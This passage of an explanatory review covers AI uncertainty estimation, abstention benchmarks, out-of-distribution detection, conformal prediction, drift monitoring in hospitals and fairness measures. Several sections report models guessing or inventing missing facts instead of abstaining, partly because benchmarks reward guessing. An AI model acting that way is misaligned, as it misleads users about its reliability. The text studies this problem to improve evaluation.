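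The method needs no access to the model's internals, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them takes more. Kalai and colleagues tested a version that needs less computation on four frontier models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, this reduced the number of wrong answers for every model. It also reduced the number of right answers, because some of the withheld answers were correct.

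Consistent answers can still be wrong. Thalassaemia can look much like iron deficiency in a routine blood test. If a patient has thalassaemia and the model answers "iron deficiency" all ten times it is asked, the semantic entropy is zero even though the answer is wrong.

### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Training a model on thousands of its own right and wrong answers might teach it to recognise even errors it would make every time. Yax and colleagues tested what models learn from such training.

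The experiments used ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The science and arithmetic questions each came in four-option and ten-option versions, which made five datasets with the medical questions. About 90% of the questions in each dataset were used for training. The rest were used for testing and covered topics that the training questions didn't, such as ophthalmology in the medical set.

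For each question, the researchers recorded two properties of the model's answer. Accuracy was the probability that the model assigned to the correct option. Consistency measured how concentrated the probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

consistency = 1 − H / log₂ M,

where M is the number of options. A model that gives each of four options 25% has a consistency of 0. A model that gives one option 97% and the others 1% each has a consistency of about 0.88. If the favoured option is right, its accuracy is 0.97. If it is wrong, its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is still 0.88.

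The researchers then trained each model to predict its accuracy before answering. They adjusted the model with a small set of extra weights and added a probe, a simple formula that reads the model's internal values. In symbols, the probe computes

confidence = σ(v · h),

where h is the list of numbers inside the model after it has read the question, v is a list of weights that the probe learns, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training reduced the squared difference between this confidence and the model's accuracy. The adjusted copy could no longer answer questions, so a working system would need the original model as well.

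On the test questions, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73, and every model improved on every dataset. Part of the increase may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of using the number a model states, since the untrained models had no working probe for comparison. Still, a developer who looked only at the correlation would probably conclude that the models had learned to recognise their errors.

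On individual medical questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was high when it reliably chose the right option, and often also when it reliably chose the same wrong one. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The arithmetic test was unusual because its questions closely resembled the training questions. The models trained on easy addition and subtraction and on harder multiplication, for example, and then met easy multiplication. To find out whether the similarity mattered, or just the subject, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all five datasets:

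| Trained on | Tested on | What confidence followed more closely | Average gap between the two correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | Accuracy | 0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Science or medicine | Consistency | 0.14 |
| Science or medicine | Any dataset | Consistency | 0.13 |

When models had trained on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency even on arithmetic, so arithmetic isn't special in itself. The researchers also used a separate model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, to measure how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the most similar training questions. Confidence tended to follow consistency instead of accuracy more as this distance increased (correlation 0.49), though distance leaves much of the variation unexplained.

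The models also picked up the consistency signal early in training and could use it on any subject, while the accuracy signal came later and carried over only to related subjects. Yax and colleagues compare using the consistency signal to reading one's own state, and using the accuracy signal to what an outside observer learns by watching someone's results. An observer who has seen a model get easy addition right and hard multiplication wrong can make a good guess about how it will do on easy multiplication, but not on ophthalmology.

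### Why consistent errors go unnoticed

Consistency is a good guide to whether an answer is right on most questions, which is why training rewards it. But suppose a model gives consistent answers to 100 questions and gets 90 of them right. A predictor that assigns 90% confidence to every consistent answer will give the ten wrong answers the same confidence as the right ones, so the errors are as hard to find as those of the system that always gave 80%.

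A predictor of this kind also cannot assign a confidence near zero to an answer that is almost certainly wrong. Its confidence is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly across the options, which gives a 25% chance of being right with four options. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, yet its accuracy on many questions was close to zero because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

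A model can't compare its answer with the truth. It has only what it learned, and a falsehood it learned well can produce the same internal signal as a fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier paper by Kalai and others, points out that large collections of training text contain many errors, including common misconceptions, and that models repeat them. The paper also describes errors about facts that the model has rarely or never seen, such as an obscure person's birthday. The model has no firm answer to repeat in these cases, so its guesses are likely to vary. Checking whether the model gives the same answer each time can catch many of these errors, but not a misconception that it has thoroughly absorbed.

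People may have a similar weakness. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw followed their self-consistency more closely than their accuracy.

The finding is limited because the models were small and picked answers from a list without reasoning first. Reasoning through a problem might expose a contradiction that a quick answer would hide. Confidence based on consistency is also still useful, as its correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on medical questions shows. But to catch errors that a model makes consistently, a hospital would need information from outside the model. It could collect outcomes for the kinds of cases the system handles, which is roughly what worked in arithmetic. It could also check answers against a database or a second model with different training, though a second model that had learned the same misconception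 would not reveal the error.

### Separating self-assessment from skill

Comparing these methods requires a fair measure of sensitivity. Servajean and Servajean argue that AUC, the usual measure, is flawed because a model can score higher just by being better at the task, without being better at assessing itself.

Their argument uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study judgements under uncertainty. For example, a model might have to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory represents the evidence in each sentence as a point on a line. The positive sentences form one bell curve and the negative sentences another. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures skill at the task, unlike the distance d in Li and Steyvers's formula, which measures the gap between the confidence of right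 and wrong answers. The model answers "positive" if the evidence lies above a threshold, and it should be more confident the further the evidence is from that threshold.

Two models that both use their evidence perfectly can have different AUCs only because the quality of their evidence differs. A model with a d′ of 1 gets about 69% of the sentences right, and one with a d′ of 3 gets about 93% right. With the threshold halfway between the curves, the theory gives the first model an AUC of about 0.66 and the second an AUC of about 0.90.

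To correct for this, Servajean and Servajean use a measure from psychology called meta-d′, which is the d′ that a perfect judge of its own evidence would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the available evidence, and a ratio of 0.75 means that they reflect only some of it.

The three models judged 10,000 to 20,000 sentences per task. In one task they judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, in another whether it came from speech or writing, and in the third whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models used much, but not all, of their evidence. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, while AUC rose and fell with d′. Mistral's model had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUC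 on the speech-or-writing task than DeepSeek had on the positive-or-negative task.

Li and Steyvers found that more accurate models also have a higher AUC, but some such link would appear even if every model assessed itself equally well. The plain AUC is still more relevant to a doctor deciding which answers to check, because the doctor needs to know how well confidence picks out the errors, whatever the reason. The M-ratio is more useful to developers, because they can use it to tell whether to improve the model's self-assessment or its skill. Without further assumptions, though, it applies only to tasks with two possible answers.

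Servajean and Servajean used the same theory to test control. They told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if it was wrong, and measured how far the threshold moved. If "positive" is the risky answer, a cautious model should require more evidence before giving it. GPT-5 moved its threshold in the right direction on every task, to more than 0.6 standard deviations from the neutral point. With a d′ of 2, a shift of 0.6 would cut the share of negative sentences wrongly called positive from 16% to about 5%, but it would also cut the share of positive sentences correctly identified from 84% to 66%. The other two models also shifted their thresholds in most cases, though not always by a meaningful amount.

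Avoiding the risky answer at random could make a model look cautious, but it would also have lowered the model's d′, which did not clearly change in 23 of 27 comparisons. The models therefore seem to have given up mainly the risky answers for which they had the least evidence. This is more encouraging than Cao and colleagues' finding that models don't consistently act on their own ratings. One difference is that the prompt here spelled out the risk.

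### Why tests reward guessing

Models often answer when they should abstain, even if they can adjust to risk. Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with even a 1% chance of success has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers choose models and training methods partly by their test scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

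*Why Language Models Hallucinate* found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below an answer with made-up details. OpenAI's 2025 comparison of two of its own models shows the effect of giving no credit for abstaining. According to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say "I don't know"?* (2026), one model abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The other ranks higher on accuracy because it got 24% right, although it abstained on only 1% and got 75% wrong.

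A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Let p be the chance that an answer is right and L the number of points that a wrong answer costs. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × L,

and abstaining scores 0. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × L, which is negative when L is greater than 1.5. So abstaining pays if a wrong answer costs more than one and a half times what a right answer earns:

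| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | Answer | Above 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | Answer | Above 50% |
| 1.5 | 0 | Either | Above 60% |
| 3 | −0.6 | Abstain | Above 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | Abstain | Above 90% |

The last column follows from setting the expected score to zero, which gives a threshold of L / (1 + L).

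Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea in human exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty, and that developers should apply it to well-known benchmarks instead of creating separate ones that few people look at. A model needs the stated penalty to determine whether 60% confidence is enough to answer. A single model could then do well under every scoring rule by guessing when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

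Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested this way on the SimpleQA questions. All four are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. They abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. The scoring also affected which method looked best. Under ordinary scoring, the check that compares two answers made every model look worse because it lowered accuracy. When the instructions stated the rule, a version of the same check improved every model's score under every penalty.

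The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but its claimed consequences are less certain. The experiment shows that a different scoring rule would make a cautious method look better, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from the tests or whether developers would respond to new ones. Kalai and colleagues also trace part of the problem to the first stage of training, which leaves unavoidable gaps in what a model knows. A better scoring rule also can't help a model abstain on consistent errors, because the model's confidence on those questions is high.

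### How often current models abstain

Some tests already penalise wrong answers. In late 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, which covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining neither raises nor lowers it. The best model in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) scored 4.8 out of a possible 100. The current version of the test has 3,000 questions, which models answer in their own words and without tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*).

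The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

It counts only the questions the model did not answer correctly, and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct one.

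Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, leads the current version with a score of 67 and the highest accuracy, 79%. The 12-point difference means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, which is roughly 12 / 21, or 57%. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each.

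A high hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean many errors. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, which is 20 / 50, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it becomes more useful and still makes only 20 errors, but its rate rises to 20 / 30, or 67%.

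A low rate can be just as misleading, because a model that never answers has a rate of zero. The rate is therefore informative only alongside accuracy. On the older version of the benchmark, the lowest rate in September 2026 was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that can't know very much, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

Reasoning models differ widely in how readily they abstain. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quotes June results from the older version of the benchmark. Of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, the share it answered wrongly instead of abstaining ranged from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 had been the most accurate model in Artificial Analysis's April results, at 57%. Together, the two figures for GPT-5.5 suggest that it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly.

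The newest models give fewer wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a score of 43 on the older version, which means about 24% wrong answers. Its successor, Fable 5.2, has half as many on the new version, even though Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. More reasoning seems to help only slightly. Fable 5.2's third-highest and highest results differ only in the reasoning setting, and accuracy rises from 77% to 79% and the score from 64 to 67. Reasoning can also backfire, as in research cited by Liu and colleagues in which reasoning models reinforced their own errors while reflecting on them and remained highly confident.

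The choice between a cautious model and a more knowledgeable one depends on how much harm an error does. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Carbon's rate is the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. This means Carbon answers no more than about 2% of all questions wrongly, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. If Carbon answered 50% correctly, Fable 5.2 would still be the better choice as long as a wrong answer did less than about three times as much harm as a right answer did good. If errors did more harm than that, Carbon would be better, provided that someone else could handle the many questions it left unanswered.

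## How can a system notice poor data or an unfamiliar case?

A model can be confident about an answer even when the data behind it are bad. If a nurse types a temperature of 73 °C instead of 37 °C, or sends an infant's X-ray to software that learned from adults, the model will still return a probability. Four different problems can spoil the data, and a system can detect some of them more easily than others:

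| Problem | Example | Can the system detect it from what it holds? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or corrupt input | A blood test that nobody ordered | Usually, if it checks before filling the gap |
| A case unlike the training data | An infant's X-ray | Sometimes, by comparing the case with training examples |
| A slow change in the stream of cases | A hospital orders a certain test less and less often | Only over many cases |
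| Training data that are wrong or leave people out | Ill patients recorded as healthy | Rarely, without outside information |

Errors in the training data are the hardest problem to detect because the model learns them as if they were true. Language models, for example, repeat misconceptions from their training text. If doctors recorded ill patients as healthy more often in one group, the model's results will also be unfair to that group. Gaps in the data are a little easier to detect. A system that stores the ages of its training patients can detect that none was under 19, but it can't detect a gap in a characteristic that nobody recorded.

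### Missing and corrupt inputs

The simplest checks compare each value with a plausible range and count the empty fields. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) accepted systolic blood pressures only between 60 and 250. This range would exclude a reading of 1,200, but not a reading of 120 that belongs to a different patient.

Many models can't run with an empty field, so developers fill it with a typical value from the training data. This can hide a problem. Eniolade's study trained and tested five models of kidney disease on 400 patients from a hospital in India, then applied them to 97 patients in Boston. The Boston records lacked seven of the 24 inputs, so every Boston patient got the typical Indian value for those seven. In the Indian test data, the models ranked every patient with the disease above every patient without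 it. In Boston, when a patient with the disease was compared with one without it, the models ranked the patient with the disease higher only 48% to 58% of the time, about as well as guessing.

This was a deliberately harsh test on few patients. The disease was also much rarer in the Boston group (24% compared with 63%), so the filled-in values may not explain the whole decline. Still, a patient with seven values filled in with typical numbers will look normal in any later check. A system should record which values it filled in, and warn the user or withhold the prediction when it has filled in too many.

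### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even with complete data, a model can be uncertain for two reasons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the cases themselves, as when the same X-ray pattern appears in patients with and without pneumonia. Epistemic uncertainty comes from training on too few cases to settle which answer is right. More training data would reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

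One way to separate them is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points, which gives an ensemble. The calculation uses entropy, the measure of spread behind semantic entropy:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement.

The average entropy on the right estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose four models estimate the chance that a patient has pneumonia:

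| Estimates | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

The average estimate is 50% for both patients, but the system should request different help for each. When all four models give 50%, training on another thousand similar X-rays probably wouldn't help, because the image doesn't contain enough information to settle the question. A different measurement, such as a blood test, might. When the models disagree, the developers need more training cases of this kind, and the patient needs a doctor who has seen such cases before.

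Models can still agree on a case that is unfamiliar to all of them. For example, ten models trained on data from adults might all mistake an infant's thymus for disease. Li and colleagues point out that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though unfamiliar cases still exist. In their experiment with pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made this kind of uncertainty less useful for detecting unfamiliar images.

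### Distance from the training examples

A more direct approach is to measure how far a new case lies from the training cases. The system usually compares features, the numbers that a model computes from an input on the way to its answer. For a single feature,

distance² = ((value − training average) / standard deviation)².

If a feature averages 10 in the training data with a standard deviation of 2, a case with a value of 18 is four standard deviations from the mean, and the system can flag it. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to many features and accounts for correlations between them.

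Distance can fail to reveal an unfamiliar case because a model learns only the features it needs for its own task. Li and colleagues trained a model to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance was larger for a dog than for a familiar image in only 53.7% of comparisons, because the features that distinguish a cat from a truck also fit a dog. Even when some features do distinguish the unfamiliar case, the system can't tell in advance which ones. Using only the relevant features improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average, but which features were relevant depended on the kind of unfamiliar image.

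Low confidence is also an unreliable sign of an unfamiliar case. Across 14 image models, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Adding an "anything else" category helps only if the developers guess what kinds of unfamiliar cases will appear. One model learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans in that category but often failed to put hamsters and mice there.

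Li and colleagues conclude that these methods measure whether an input is unusual for the model, when they should measure whether it comes from a different population. Their evidence is strong for new kinds of object in everyday pictures. Detection can still be useful, and larger models do it better, but even the largest model they tested had an error of more than 5% that no distance measure could remove.

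Generative models, which learn how likely an image is, can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than their own training data, so rejecting images with a low likelihood is less reliable than it once seemed. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means that the model rates an image as more likely. The house numbers scored 2.39, compared with 3.39 for the training pictures and 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 pictures.

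If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet a typical sequence has about 60. Similarly, a generative model can assign a high likelihood to a very plain image that doesn't resemble its training images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore tested whether the likelihood was typical rather than high, which worked in several of the difficult cases. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images always got the highest likelihoods, and that correcting for simplicity greatly improved detection. Li and colleagues found that a modern image generator can still fail badly at detection.

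### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction takes a different approach. It replaces the single answer with a set of answers, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose a hospital wants its sets to contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. It takes 99 X-rays that the model did not train on and whose diagnoses it knows. For each one it computes

score = 1 − the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis,

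and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. It then takes the score in position 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 15%:

| Patient | Pneumonia | Bronchitis | Heart failure | No disease | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 6% | 3% | 1% | Pneumonia |
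| B | 55% | 30% | 10% | 5% | Pneumonia, bronchitis |
| C | 35% | 25% | 22% | 18% | All four |

Including the new patient's, there are 100 scores, and the new patient's score is equally likely to be in any position among them. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, in which case the set contains the right diagnosis. This guarantee holds however poor the model is, although a poor model will produce larger sets.

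The argument depends on the new patient being exchangeable with the 99 others. *WATCH* (2025) defines exchangeability to mean that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. Suppose the hospital had used the same 15% threshold for the four-month-old girl whose X-ray scored 88% for disease. "No disease" would have scored only 12%, so the set would have contained only "disease", which was wrong.

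In Eniolade's study, the sets were meant to contain the right answer for 90% of patients. They did for 80% to 98% of the Indian test patients, depending on the model, but for only 21% to 25% of the Boston patients. The sets did not get larger to reflect the uncertainty, and four of the five models gave exactly one answer for at least 80% of the Boston patients. The fifth returned an empty set for about half of them, which a doctor could at least recognise as a warning.

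The guarantee also holds only on average. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested it on photographs of seven skin conditions. The sets met the overall target, but they contained the right answer too often for harmless moles and not often enough for melanoma, a dangerous cancer. When there are only two possible answers, the sets may also be uninformative, because a system could meet a 90% target by answering "benign or malignant" for 90% of patients and being wrong about the rest.

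Recalibration can repair the guarantee. When Mehrtens and colleagues moved a tumour detector to new clinics, its prediction sets missed their target until they recalibrated it on 1,000 images with known diagnoses from those clinics. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) proposes a way to estimate and reduce the shortfall using new cases whose answers are not yet known. In its tests, *CLEAR* (2025), a method that combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, still worked under shifts where standard conformal methods failed.

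A conformal method can also reject a case entirely. COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), compares each patient's data with stored examples of patients with and without sepsis. If the data match neither group well enough, perhaps because too many values are missing, it labels the case "indeterminate". *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past records from a hospital not included in its training data. COMPOSER gave 85% fewer false alarms in intensive care than a simpler neural network.

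That figure doesn't isolate the benefit of rejecting cases, because COMPOSER also handles missing data differently from the simpler network. The share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, which suggests that correct alarms became much rarer too, though some of those lost may have been repeats for the same patient. Shashikumar and colleagues concede that doctors may not know what to do with an "indeterminate" result. They suggest dividing such results into categories, so that missing data, for instance, could prompt more laboratory tests.

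### Changes over time

A hospital's patients, equipment and habits change over time, and a model can become less accurate even if no single case looks unusual. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on data from 2008–2010 to intensive care patients admitted in 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89.

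The change can also be sudden. Many US hospitals use an alert called the Epic Sepsis Model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared its alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained.

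Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, because the remaining patients were sicker. Another tool, the COVID-19 vulnerability index, clearly failed. During development, it ranked a patient with a bad outcome above one without in 73% of comparisons. Among patients who actually had COVID-19, it did so in between 36% and 56% of comparisons, according to *Implementation of the COVID-19 Vulnerability Index Across an International Network*.

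Drift monitoring tries to detect such changes before nurses have to. Waiting for outcomes is slow, so Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, looked only at a model's predictions. The model estimated the risk of death within two weeks for patients at seven Toronto hospitals. A statistical test compared its recent predictions, in a moving window of 14 days, with those for earlier patients. The test measures

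gap = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups.

A system can check for a shift in its data by using a statistical test to measure the gap between two groups of data. The gap is near zero if the groups are alike, and the system raises an alarm when the gap is larger than chance would explain. At one hospital, this method detected a drop in the use of two blood tests, which coincided with worse predictions for patients with respiratory disease. It found no shift over the pandemic as a whole, but it did find one in April 2020, during the first wave. Updating the model after each alarm worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule.

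A test like this can't detect a shift in which only the outcomes change. If a new treatment halved the death rate among the same kinds of patients, the model's predicted death risks would look the same as before but would all be too high. An alarm also doesn't show how much harm a shift does. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the size of the signal barely correlated with how far the prediction sets fell short (0.19 at most). The model's reliance on its most important input predicted the shortfall better, with a correlation of 0.85, though across only 16 tasks. Developers can measure this reliance before they deploy a model.

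Monitoring is harder when a model updates itself. Some monitors convert each new case into a conformal score and raise an alarm if too many scores are extreme. This method also assumes exchangeability, and *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) shows that the assumption can fail when the monitor uses the same scores as a model that is adapting to them. A hospital is safer with a monitor that doesn't depend on the model's own updates.

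### What language models notice

A language model has no fixed list of inputs to check for empty fields, so it has to work out what information a question requires. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. They found that extra training in reasoning made models abstain 24% less often on unanswerable questions, and that the models often invented the missing information. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models carry an internal signal that a problem can't be solved but fail to express it, which is another case of monitoring without control.

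Newer models do better, at least when they can ask for missing information. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models reports of hospital incidents and asked whether Minnesota's rules required the hospital to report them to the state. The models could question a simulated records system. In the 1,362 cases where the report lacked a decisive fact, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to ask anything 9.4% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 12.0% and GPT-5.5 16.0%. Three models with special medical training failed to ask in about 99% of these cases, possibly because that training rewarded confident answers in a single turn.

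Unlike the test of BODHI, this one also included complete reports, so it could detect needless questions. Gemini's scores imply that about 86% of the reports it asked about were missing something. The small model Llama-3.1-8B asked nearly as often when facts were missing, but by the same calculation, only about 32% of the reports it asked about were incomplete, and its questions seldom concerned the missing fact. The reports were synthetic, but two safety experts checked a sample and agreed with almost all the intended answers.

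Another 257 reports had all the facts, but the rules were ambiguous, so more information would not have helped. The right response was to refer the case to a person, which GPT-5.5 did 66.5% of the time and the older GPT-5 did 7.8% of the time.

Models also have trouble noticing that something doesn't exist. In *MIST* (2026), a test of smart-home assistants, Gemini 2.5 Pro overlooked only 10.6% of ambiguous requests. But every Gemini 2.5 model went wrong more than 70% of the time when a user asked for a device the home didn't have.

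Models lack information about events after their training data end. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, asked models to pick values for 2,226 dated US financial facts, such as share prices and inflation, and to state whether they knew each answer or were guessing. GPT-5 said it was guessing on every scored fact from after its knowledge cutoff. It also said it was guessing on 46% of the earlier facts, but it got 75% of those right, compared with about 27% by chance. Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite error. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming to know the answers for seven more quarters.

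*LLMLagBench* (2025) puts the end of Llama 3.3's training data at about October 2023. The model may have learned about recent events but not recent share prices, so a single cutoff date can mislead. *LLMLagBench* also describes a model that gave health advice based on outdated thresholds without any sign of doubt. Developers can measure when a model's knowledge of a subject ends and supply that date.

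### Giving the system a record of its training data

The developers can do the same for other facts that a system can't infer. A written record of a dataset could state where and when the collectors gathered the data, how many people of each age and sex it includes, whom they excluded, what equipment they used, who assigned the labels and any known errors. Shashikumar and colleagues mention a related idea, a "model facts" label that lists a model's version, validation, intended uses and warnings. But a doctor on a night shift may not read the label, in which case it won't help.

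Software can turn some entries in such a record, like the age range, into automatic checks. Other entries, such as "few patients from rural clinics", are hard to turn into a rule, but developers can include them in a language model's instructions or let the model look them up.

The model also needs instructions for questions that the record doesn't cover. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study, gave models reference material that answered only part of each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover. Adding one sentence that told it to stay within the material reduced this to zero. The same sentence cut the rate from 90% to 6% for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, but that model then also withheld answers to 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

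Instructions to a system can't make up for a poor record of its data. If nobody noted the patients' skin colour in a collection of skin photographs, the record can't show whether the collection leaves out people with dark skin. Whoever keeps the record can still write down that this information is missing, so that the system can at least warn a doctor that its accuracy on dark skin is unknown.

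## How can a system measure bias in the decisions it has made?

A good record of the training data can reveal possible bias before a system makes any decisions. Once the system is in use, its decisions provide more direct evidence. Bias as unequal treatment shows only across many cases, so measuring it means counting, for example, how often a lender refuses people from each group. Software can do this counting for models used in lending, hiring or medicine, and also for language models, without relying on their descriptions of their own biases.

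### Three measures that conflict

Suppose a lender's model approves or refuses loans for people from two groups. The simplest measure of bias is the difference between the groups' approval rates. Another is the difference in their error rates, which are the share of good payers the model refuses and the share of bad payers it approves. Researchers call equal approval rates demographic parity, and equality in both error rates equalised odds.

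The third measure is the difference in calibration, which shows whether a score means the same thing in both groups. If 80% of the group A applicants with a score of 80% repay, but only 65% of the group B applicants with that score do, the score overestimates group B's chance of repaying. For a model that outputs only yes or no, the closest equivalent is the share of approved applicants in each group who repay.

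These measures conflict when the groups have different base rates, which here means different shares of people who would repay:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Good payers approved | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Bad payers approved | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Approval rate | 55% | 45% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 45 of 55 (82%) | 30 of 45 (67%) |

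The error rates are equal, but the other two measures are not. If b is the base rate, s the share of good payers approved and f the share of bad payers approved, then

approval rate = b × s + (1 − b) × f.

If a model approves the same share of good payers (s) in both groups, and the same share of bad payers (f), the gap in approval rates equals the difference in the groups' repayment rates times (s − f). Here that is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. Closing the gap while keeping the error rates equal would require s = f. The model would then approve good and bad payers equally often, as it would if it chose at random.

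A perfect model would approve only the 60 good payers in group A and the 40 in group B. Its error rates and calibration would be the same for both groups, but its approval rates would differ by 20 points. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) explains that real models, which are imperfect, can't have both equal error rates and equally accurate predictions for each group when base rates differ. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) shows that equal average scores also conflict with calibration, because a calibrated model's average score for each group has to match that group's base rate.

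A dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether people will reoffend, arose from this conflict. The news organisation ProPublica found that the software's error rates differed between Black and white Americans. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the scores were calibrated. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, an article in a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, recounts the exchange and notes that no model could have satisfied both sides except in special cases, such as perfect prediction.

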